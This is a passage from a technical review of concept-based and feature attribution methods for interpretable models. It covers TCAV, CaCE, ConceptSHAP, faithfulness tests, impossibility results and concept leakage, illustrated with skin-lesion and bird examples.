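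| Dots | 0.95 | 0.686 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.0065 |
| Irregular vessels | 0.20 | 0.959 | 0.594 | 0.073 | 0.0213 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. If the clinic requires 95% confidence, checking for vessels is the only single check that could allow a diagnosis, and gradient times input ranks it last. This is a serious fault in medicine, because a sign that the detector has missed by definition has a low predicted probability.

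Gradient times input also depends on how the concept is worded. If the designers had named the concept "no irregular vessels", a prediction of 0.97 would have become 0.03, and the size of the score would have dropped from 0.417 to 0.013, though the prediction would have carried the same information. Gain is the same under either wording and equals the product of the two sizes, 0.417 × 0.013 = 0.0054.

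Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0.5 avoids this problem. The vessels score 0.214 at a probability of 0.97 and −0.214 at 0.03, so ranking by absolute value treats the two cases alike. But any concept with a probability of exactly 0.5, the most uncertain value, then scores zero, however much it affects the output. A different baseline would instead give a score of zero to concepts whose probability equals that baseline.

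### Concept scores for models without a concept layer

Ordinary neural networks don't predict named concepts, so there is no q_k to differentiate, but researchers have adapted the same ideas to these models. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) matches each concept method with its counterpart for ordinary inputs: TCAV with the gradient, CaCE with leaving out one input, and ConceptSHAP with Shapley values.

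*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To measure how much a network relies on stripes when it recognises zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart by their activations (internal values) in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

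The sensitivity of the zebra score h to stripes in image x is the gradient of h along this direction:

S(x) = ∇h(activations of x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. Training on random pictures also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues train each concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5.

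The score counts only signs, so a concept that slightly raises the output on every picture scores 1, the same as one that raises it greatly. All three concepts in the lesion model have positive weights, so TCAV applied to the concept layer would give each a score of 1 and would not rank them.

TCAV can also give a high score to a concept that the network ignores. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and changing only a bar's colour did not change its predictions. TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, probably because colour was correlated with orientation.

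Their alternative, the causal concept effect (CaCE), compares the average output with the concept switched on and switched off:

CaCE(C) = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

The "do" notation means changing the concept while keeping everything else in the image the same. In the experiment with bars, the CaCE of colour was correctly zero. But CaCE is an average, so it can also be zero when a concept raises the output on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the other half.

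Changing the colour of a drawn bar is easy, but removing a car from a street photograph requires a model that can generate a realistic image without it. Goyal and colleagues train such a model and acknowledge that it may reproduce the correlations it was meant to remove, for example by adding cars when asked for bicycles. A concept bottleneck model makes the comparison much simpler, because a − b is the effect of switching a concept on or off in a single case. However, this difference measures only the front-end model's response, not how the other detectors would respond to a changed image.

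Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, look at how much of a model's accuracy a set of concepts can account for. Their completeness score for a set S is

η(S) = (best accuracy using only the concepts in S − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)

ConceptSHAP divides η among the concepts by using it in place of v in the Shapley formula. Unlike rules that consider one concept at a time, it assigns credit to concepts that matter only together. On the form that needs exactly one of two boxes ticked, each box has zero gain, but ConceptSHAP gives each box 0.5 because η is 0 when one box is known and 1 when both are.

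A concept with a higher ConceptSHAP score doesn't necessarily have a larger effect on the output. Yeh and colleagues extracted four concepts from a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Direct criticism ("worst", "awful") scored 0.280, and milder negative wording ("not", "even") scored 0.306. Adding five phrases typical of direct criticism to every test review lowered the average output from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding five typical of the milder wording lowered it only to 0.364. The researchers suggest that the milder concept scored higher because it helps identify weakly negative reviews that the other concept misses.

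TCAV, CaCE and ConceptSHAP score concepts for a class or a whole dataset. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* criticises TCAV-based methods and ConceptSHAP for neglecting what is particular to each case. A class-level score used as a review order has the same weakness as the front-end weights, because it sends the reviewer to the same concepts in every case of that class.

### Tests of attribution as a review order

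Shin and colleagues tested gradient times input as one of their selection rules on the CUB bird photographs. Since the task has 200 classes, they added up the absolute scores over all of them:

s_k = Σ_j |q_k · ∂f_j/∂q_k|

where f_j is the output for class j. This order beat random choice when the simulated reviewer corrected one concept at a time. It didn't when she answered whole questions, such as what colour the wing is, although ranking by uncertainty still did.

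The formula may explain why. The probabilities of the possible wing colours add up to about 1 whether the detectors assign nearly all the probability to black or split it between black and brown. If the colours have similar gradients, the question about wing colour gets nearly the same average score in both cases, so the score can't be used to identify the question that needs an answer.

A shared budget made little difference to this rule. Shin and colleagues explain that their front-end model is linear, so each gradient is a weight that stays the same for every photograph. Only the probabilities vary, and a higher probability raises the score even when it means the detector is more certain.

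In the synthetic data, the rule worked best when most concepts were absent and got worse as the share of absent concepts approached 50%. When few concepts are present, those few determine the output and are easy to identify from contribution scores. About 80% of the concept values in CUB are absent, so its bird photographs were a favourable test.

Zhang and colleagues compared two orders for correcting cases that a logistic regression had misclassified. One ranked concepts by absolute weight, and the other by what they call potential gain:

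|∂f/∂c_k| · |c*_k − ĉ_k|

Here ĉ_k is the predicted score and c*_k is the concept's assumed value, which is 1 if its weight for the correct class is positive and 0 otherwise. For the second lesion, assuming it is a melanoma, this gives 0.5 for pigmentation, 0.6 for dots and 0.09 for vessels. Vessels rank last because their predicted score is close to 1.

Ranking by potential gain required fewer corrections than ranking by absolute weight on CUB, Derm7pt and RIVAL10, though the paper shows the counts only in a graph. RIVAL10 has 26,000 images of everyday objects and animals, and 18 concepts. The model already classified 99.2% of its test images correctly, so the RIVAL10 comparison covers fewer than 1% of them.

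This is weaker evidence about human review than it seems, because potential gain uses the correct class, which a reviewer doesn't know. The procedure, as the paper describes it, also sets concept k to the assumed value c*_k, whether or not that value is true of the image. The experiment therefore measures how few edits will produce the desired answer. It does show that a ranking should account for how far a prediction can still move, which a fixed weight doesn't.

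*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) compares a linear attribution ranking with one based on decision trees and with a random ranking. The linear ranking multiplies each concept's predicted value by its coefficient for every class, and puts first the concepts whose absolute products vary most between classes. The tree-based ranking uses a sum of small trees trained to imitate the front-end model. Each tree combines up to three concepts, and the reviewer starts with the combination whose contribution varies most between classes. To keep the comparison fair, the linear and random rankings also supply concepts in sets of the same size.

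To test the rankings on text, three doctoral students labelled the concepts in a small number of misclassified news articles and restaurant reviews. The researchers then corrected a linear model's concepts in the order each ranking gave until the model's prediction was correct. The tree-based ranking needed the fewest rounds and left the fewest cases uncorrected, while the linear ranking did worse than random choice.

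In one restaurant review, the model predicted five stars instead of four because it gave too much weight to "customer expectations", a concept that wasn't in the text. The tree-based ranking flagged this concept in its first set, and none of the other rankings led to a correct prediction. But the sample was small, and the paper reports results for the two text datasets together in a graph, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

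On bird photographs, the tree-based ranking also clearly outperformed the linear one when both supplied corrections to the same linear model. This may be partly because the model uses raw concept scores instead of probabilities. A concept with a probability of 0.5 has a raw score of 0, so its product with any coefficient is 0 and the linear ranking puts it last. For the second lesion, the products would be 0 for pigmentation, 1.7 for dots and 10.4 for vessels. The text models use ratings from a language model, so this explanation may not apply to them.

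Another comparison, on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB whose backgrounds change between training and testing, also used the trees as the front-end model. The tree model reached the same accuracy after 7 sets of corrections as the linear model did after 30. But the tree model received corrections as zeros and ones, while the linear model received typical values from the training data, so the difference can't be attributed to the ranking alone.

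The tree-based ranking succeeded and is itself an attribution method, so these results don't show that every form of attribution is a poor guide. It succeeded even though it rounds each concept to present or absent, which discards the detectors' uncertainty. This suggests that accounting for combinations of concepts can matter a great deal. None of the three studies tested gain as Joren and colleagues define it, so the case for preferring gain to attribution is mainly mathematical.

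### Where attribution is the right tool

Attribution is better suited to finding out what a model relies on in general. Suppose a hiring model predicts an applicant's sex from a photograph with near certainty and uses it in its decision. The gain from checking that prediction is close to zero because the check would almost certainly confirm it, so a ranking by gain would not send it to a reviewer. If an attribution score reflects what the model uses, it can reveal the problem, and the remedy is to change the model.

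Kim and colleagues used TCAV to audit widely used image classifiers in this way and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

They also checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions of varying reliability, then tested the networks without captions to see how much each had depended on the picture. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

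In a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV showed that aneurysms had a strong influence on grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1. Checking each patient for aneurysms would not have fixed the problem, because the error was in how the model used the concept.

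## Why attribution rankings can misreport what a model relies on

An attribution score must reflect what a model's output depends on if it is to reveal, for example, that a hiring model uses applicants' sex. Researchers call this property faithfulness. It differs from plausibility, which is how sensible an explanation looks. A map that highlights a bird's wing is a plausible explanation for the label "blackbird", but the network may have used the branch the bird was sitting on.

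Nobody has a list of what a large neural network relies on, so researchers test a ranking's faithfulness indirectly. They damage the model, remove inputs, or train a model so that they know in advance what it relies on.

### Competing measures of faithfulness

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three common measures and finds that they disagree. Infidelity is the gap between the output changes the scores predict and the actual changes. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the top-ranked features are removed (larger is better). Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept (smaller is better).

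Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a model outputs 1 for any lesion that has dots or irregular vessels, a lesion has both, and the explanation names only the dots. Keeping only the dots leaves the output at 1, so the explanation is perfect by sufficiency. Removing the dots also leaves the output at 1, so the explanation fails completely by comprehensiveness. If the model requires both features, either change drops the output to 0, so the explanation fails by sufficiency and is perfect by comprehensiveness.

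Some papers also count a method as faithful if it is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods such as integrated gradients pass this test automatically because they are designed to be complete.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which the scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model must have been trained to handle those interventions. The second condition favours front-end models trained on true concept values, because reviewers enter the same zeros and ones. A network trained on whole photographs has usually not been trained on photographs with half their pixels greyed out.

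### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

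The maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no training.

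Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still looked like the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the order of the pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as randomisation began.

For the second lesion, the probabilities are 0.5 for pigmentation, 0.7 for dots and 0.97 for vessels. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, gradient times input is proportional to 0.5, 1.4 and 2.91. If the weights become 2, −2 and 2, the scores become 1.0, −1.4 and 1.94. Dots now lower the output, but the order by absolute size is the same because much of it comes from the probabilities rather than the model.

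*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a replication, found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified were sensitive to random weights, which fits the original result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues, however, that the outcome depends on the task. It used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one object determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. Its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. In a photograph of a single bird, a map may outline the bird whether or not the network has learned anything.

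Failing the test on one dataset rules out a method for that task, but the method may still depend on the model elsewhere. Passing proves even less about whether a method is good, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

Removal tests take away the inputs that a method ranks highest and measure how much accuracy falls. But the damaged images are unlike anything the network was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of each photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection, and accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the drop occurred because the images were unfamiliar, not because information was lost.

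Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), avoids this problem. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with one attribution method, replaces the top 10% to 90% with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. On all three datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking, whatever share of the pixels was removed.

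Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, was no better than random.

ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one that the attributions describe, a weakness that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose white wings and white bellies always occur together, and a bird classifier uses only the wing. After the wing is removed, a retrained classifier can use the belly instead without losing accuracy. The wing would then appear unimportant under ROAR, even though the original classifier relied on it. Accuracy falls only when both are removed, which is why Hooker and colleagues tested several levels of pixel removal.

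Later work has also cast doubt on this ranking of attribution methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, are biased towards blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two top-ranked methods removed whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so the bias may explain some of their higher scores. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examined deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add pixels in order of rank without retraining, and found that the best-scoring method depended heavily on what replaced the missing pixels. The original reason for retraining still holds, but anyone who claims that one method is the most faithful should state the replacement used and check that the result holds with others.

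### Planting a known dependence

Researchers can also build datasets in which they know which feature an accurate model must use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reassigns the labels in an image dataset so that the original content predicts them poorly, then adds a feature, such as a watermark, that predicts them well. A network that achieves high accuracy on these data must be using the watermark, so a faithful attribution method should give high scores to its pixels. Without the relabelling, the network could achieve high accuracy by using the original content instead.

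Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of models in which the same feature mattered to different degrees. Some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to features that mattered little. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses synthetic networks and synthetic data, so the features each network relies on are known for certain, though the paper acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real networks and data.

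In these tests the analyst knows what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) covers the harder case in which the analyst doesn't. The researchers trained models to rely on planted signals and tested feature attribution, concept activation and a method that ranks training examples. All three were ineffective when the signal was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a signal it did not use.

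*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation in this setting and argues that some may detect unknown signals after all. But a planted watermark is strong and sits in one place, so a method that finds it may still miss a real model's reliance on something faint or spread across the image.

### When a score says nothing about the effect of a change

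People often use a feature's attribution score to predict how the output would respond if that feature changed slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a family of attribution methods can do no better than guessing at this task.

The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) and integrated gradients. A linear method gives each feature the score it would get alone if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature.

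Suppose two models each use only the width of a lesion, the lesion is 8 mm wide, and the baseline is 0 mm. Model A's output rises steadily from 0.1 at 0 mm to 0.5 at 8 mm and keeps rising. Model B's output rises from 0.1 at 0 mm to 0.7 at 6 mm, then falls to 0.5 at 8 mm and keeps falling. Because width is the only feature, completeness means its score must be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in both models. But a slightly wider lesion would raise model A's output and lower model B's.

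The reverse also happens. Model C behaves exactly like A between 7 and 9 mm but outputs 0.5 at 0 mm, so its score is zero even though its output is just as sensitive to width as A's in that range. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the same curves can be added to functions of the other features.

The theorem states this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the user's chance of correctly recognising a model of one kind, such as "rising", and sensitivity is the chance for the other kind, such as "falling". Each is measured on the model of that kind on which the user does worst. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both. A user who reads every score of 0.4 as "rising" is always right about A and always wrong about B, so specificity is 1 and sensitivity is 0. No way of reading the scores can make the two add up to more than 1.

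The result needs two further assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the case, with some of the baseline lying outside the range the question concerns. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave differently near the case than elsewhere, which rules out linear models but not neural networks.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues address this limitation in two ways. For a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to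 chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

Gradients can do better because they describe the model at the case being explained. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect sensitivity to a small enough change, but they can fail for larger changes.

The most dependable way to avoid this problem is to change the features and observe the output. One test is whether a 5% change in a single feature can move the output by at least 1%, in a model whose output can't change faster than its input. Their formula gives five random trials a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of features changed together, and for ten features they estimate roughly 20,000.

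A yes-or-no concept needs only two trials, one with the concept present and one with it absent. Their outputs are a and b in the gain formula, so gain avoids the problem. The theorem doesn't apply to the lesion model in any case, because its concepts have two values and a logistic regression can't reverse direction as model B does.

Front-end models that combine concepts can still produce the same kind of failure. Suppose a form is valid only if exactly one of two boxes is ticked. Both are ticked, and the baseline is an empty form. Both forms are invalid, so the boxes' scores must add up to zero. By symmetry, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each box a score of zero, even though unticking either box would make the form valid.

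### Disagreement between methods

Analysts often run several methods on the same prediction and get different rankings. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The researchers also tested six methods on four datasets and found that disagreement was common. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, respondents either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or had no rule.

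Nearly all interviewees thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, so the researchers measure agreement between rankings. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two rankings share. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same positions.

Feature agreement can mislead when there are few concepts to rank. Two random rankings of Derm7pt's seven concepts share 71% of their top five on average, compared with under 5% for the 112 bird concepts. A team comparing rankings of a few concepts should therefore look at the first one or two places.

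Two methods can disagree and both be right. In the third lesion, the detectors gave irregular vessels a probability of only 0.2. The gradient ranks vessels second because a change in that probability could change the output considerably, while gradient times input ranks them last because they contributed little to the output.

The baseline matters for the same reason. With a baseline of no concepts, integrated gradients ranked the vessels first in the second lesion. If the baseline instead comes from a clinic where 95% of lesions have irregular vessels, 20% have dots and half have pigmentation, the dots score 0.086, the vessels 0.010 and pigmentation 0. The first set of scores explains why the output is higher than for a lesion with none of the features, and the second why it is higher than for a typical patient. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the choice of baseline changed how well integrated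 gradients predicted the effects of changes, and that there was no way to know in advance which baseline would work.

One recent criticism rests on a similar confusion. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that Shapley values, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case) and other common methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical link to the target but help a model cancel out noise. Suppose a lesion's darkness score also depends on the lighting. A model can correct for the brightness of the room, even though brightness has nothing to do with melanoma. A high importance score for brightness then correctly reports that the model relies on it, but would mislead someone who took it as evidence about the disease. Brightness also matters to a reviewer, because a wrong value could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

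Deliberate manipulation is harder to excuse. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP are open to attack. Both methods run the model on altered copies of the input, many of them unrealistic. A developer can therefore build a model that discriminates on real cases but gives harmless outputs on the altered copies, so that the explanation doesn't reveal the discrimination. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that for any score, some model gets that score while behaving exactly the same near the case. Developers can't use this trick with a logistic front-end model whose weights are published, but they can with a neural network.

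### Instability in concept activation vectors

TCAV finds a concept's direction in a network from example images, so its results depend on the examples as well as the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same scene classifier to train two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on the ADE20k image collection and one on Pascal. The vectors separated the concepts well in both collections, but the average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

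The image collections differ in what they show. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a simpler method that explains a class by its correlation with labelled concepts. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE20k, but by plaything and road when they used Pascal. The researchers recommend using example images that resemble the model's training data.

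They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The class "bathroom" was easier to recognise than the toilet, shower and bathtub in its explanation, so it is doubtful that the model recognises the objects first and infers the room from them.

A concept's measured influence can also depend on the layer examined. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes so that they would know which concepts an accurate network has to use. In one network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class when measured at one layer and a negative influence when measured at the next, although both layers encoded shapes accurately. The layers split evenly on the direction of influence for only 5.5% of concept and class pairs in the synthetic data and 2.1%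 in a network trained on ImageNet, but less extreme disagreement was more common.

Correlated concepts cause a different error. In one version of the dataset, triangles were the only red shapes. A network that had to detect striped triangles got high TCAV scores for stripes, triangles and red. But it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images correctly, so it probably didn't need them to be red. The vector for red also partly represented "triangle".

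Nicolson and colleagues then turned to melanoma, using Derm7pt images to define the concepts. When the counterexamples were random images, the vectors for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, while guessing would give about 50%. When the counterexamples were lesions lacking the concept, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vector for regular vessels was now closest to the one for irregular vessels, probably because both used the same counterexamples. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores.

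This is troubling because the scores looked convincing. Many were consistent across layers, and those for irregular features were high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. An analyst who checked only whether the results made medical sense would have accepted them. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts, and checking whether a vector depends on where the concept appears in the image, but they don't recommend abandoning the method.

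An attacker can also tamper with the example images that define a concept. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) made small changes to these images without changing the network. They could make stripes appear irrelevant to classifying zebras, or corgis relevant to classifying honeycombs. The changes sometimes worked on networks other than the one they were designed for, so an attacker may not need access to the model.

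A concept bottleneck model avoids these ranking problems because it gives each concept its own score, so nobody has to find a direction for the concept afterwards. But its detectors can also confuse correlated concepts, and leakage can affect their scores.

### Which faults affect a short list of concepts

Several of the best-known criticisms of attribution are specific to pixels. A list of concepts has no outline that an edge detector could imitate, and it can't be blurry. Removing a concept is also more natural than removing pixels. Setting "dots" to absent describes an ordinary lesion, and retraining a logistic regression without the concept takes seconds. The exception is concepts that are alternative answers to one question, such as wing colour. If every other wing colour is already absent, setting "black wing" to absent describes a bird whose wings have no colour, so it is better to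 switch the answer to another colour.

Correlated inputs are still a problem when the inputs are concepts. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that it orders every pair of features. If white wings and white bellies always occur together, for example, two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different ones. The ranking must then be wrong about at least one classifier, change between them, or leave the two features tied.

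*Signal or noise?* trained networks to classify electrocardiograms from different random starting points. They all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. This is a problem for anyone using the maps to discover which parts of a heartbeat matter medically. It is less serious for concept review, because the reviewer only needs to know what one particular model uses. However, a team that retrains its model should expect the order of the concepts to change and shouldn't reuse an old list.

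The nearest recent test on concept-like features comes from language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and compared attribution scores for 116 of them with the effect of artificially strengthening each one. The correlation between a feature's importance score and the size of its effect was about 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction of the effect no better than chance. The linear classifier's own weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

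Correlations this weak would be a poor basis for choosing the top three concepts to check. With a bottleneck model, a team can instead calculate the real effect of switching each concept on and off, which takes 14 calculations for seven yes-or-no concepts. Any attribution ranking that disagrees with the size or direction of these effects is unsuitable for predicting what a correction will do.

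## Leakage, missing concepts and wrong concept labels

Switching a concept on and off shows how the output depends on the model's "dots" unit, but not whether that unit holds information only about dots. If the unit's score also carries clues about the diagnosis, a ranking can pick out the right unit and still mislead the reviewer about the concept. A ranking also can't flag a concept that the designers left off the list.

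### What a score can carry that a yes-or-no answer can't

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond the concepts' meaning and the front-end model uses it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps the model predict the label "male".

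A small example of how this affects review has 200 lesions and a model with a single concept, dots. All 50 melanomas have dots, and so do 50 of the 150 benign lesions. The detector and the front-end model learned jointly, and the detector gives dots a score of 0.8 in melanomas and 0.6 in benign lesions. The front-end model takes this score, q, directly and computes f(q) = σ(20(q − 0.7)).

| Lesions | Number | Score for dots | Output | Output after a correct check |
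|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with dots | 50 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Benign with dots | 50 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Benign without dots | 100 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, every concept prediction and every diagnosis is right. But half the lesions with dots are benign, so a model given only whether dots were present could get at most 75% of the diagnoses right. The other 25 percentage points come from the difference between concept predictions of 0.6 and 0.8.

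For a benign lesion with dots, the gain from checking is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the lesion goes to the top of the list. The reviewer sees dots and correctly enters a 1, but this raises the output from 0.12 to almost 1 and changes a correct diagnosis into a false alarm. If she checks every lesion, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

Recalibrating the detector would remove this leak, because every lesion scored 0.6 or 0.8 has dots, so both scores would become 1. But a calibrated detector can leak too. If 60% of the lesions scored 0.6 and 80% of those scored 0.8 have dots, the scores are calibrated. They can still separate the classes if dots are easier to see in melanomas.

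Researchers described the problem soon after concept bottleneck models came back into use. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps to show that a concept detector can be accurate without relying only on its concept's features. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) then showed that continuous scores let the front-end model exploit information about other concepts or the final label. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers and Havasi and colleagues (2022) as showing that leakage occurs when the concepts don't capture everything in the input that matters for the label. The lesion model is an example, because dots alone can't separate the two classes.

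In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in trained models. Their task had two yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive if either was present. When training put very little weight on the concepts, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept itself.

### Measuring leakage

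Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, as the lesion model shows. Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the predicted concepts ĉ add to what the true concepts c already reveal about the label y:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. In the lesion example, knowing whether dots are present leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for the half of lesions with dots and none for the rest, an average of 0.5 bits. Also knowing the score removes this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

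In practice nobody knows these uncertainties, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them with two classifiers, one given only the true concepts and one also given the predictions. When they reduced the leakage in synthetic data, the estimate generally fell, as it should. However, it was unstable with some classifiers and occasionally negative, which is impossible for the true value.

Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

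CTL_k = max(0, I(ĉ_k, y)/H(y) − I(c_k, y)/H(y))

where I is the information one variable gives about the other. In the example, the score for dots removes all the uncertainty about the diagnosis and the true answer removes 38% of it, so CTL is 0.62. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

Parisini and colleagues' most useful evidence comes from pairs of models with almost the same concept and label accuracy. In a task with rendered 3D shapes, both models in the pair were 100% accurate. After the researchers replaced every concept with its true value, one still matched a front-end model trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets and settings, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged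 from 0.49 to 0.84 and was lowest for skin lesions, one of the two real datasets.

CTL scores each concept separately, so Parisini and colleagues suggest using it to judge how risky each intervention is. A review tool could warn about a high-scoring concept or keep it off the list. But CTL misses information that is visible only when several concepts are combined, which the joint measure of Makonnen and colleagues would in principle detect. Both measures need true concept labels, so a team has to collect some first.

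A low CTL score doesn't prove that the concepts drive the output. Skirzyński and colleagues measured one trained copy of each of four architectures and found a CTL of 0.002 for the energy-based model (ECBM), compared with 0.052 for the standard model. Until someone intervenes, ECBM predicts the label from the image, so it can do this without encoding extra information in its concepts.

### The robot benchmark

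We can rarely tell from a real dataset why a correction failed, because nobody knows the true rule or whether the list of concepts is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of drawings of fictional robots that a model must classify as "Glorps" or "Drents". A known formula gives each robot's probability of being a Glorp from its body parts. Pointy feet count most, antennae and the shape of the head, body, ears and mouth count somewhat less, and knees and elbows lower the probability.

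The researchers trained the same four architectures as in the Sudoku test on five sets of concepts. The true set has the seven concepts in the formula other than elbows, which they withheld from every set. The discovered set has the twelve concepts that annotators would list after seeing only the training robots. The machine-labelled set has the same twelve, labelled by CLIP, a model that relates images to text. A language model wrote the fourth set, and the fifth has single words ranked by CLIP.

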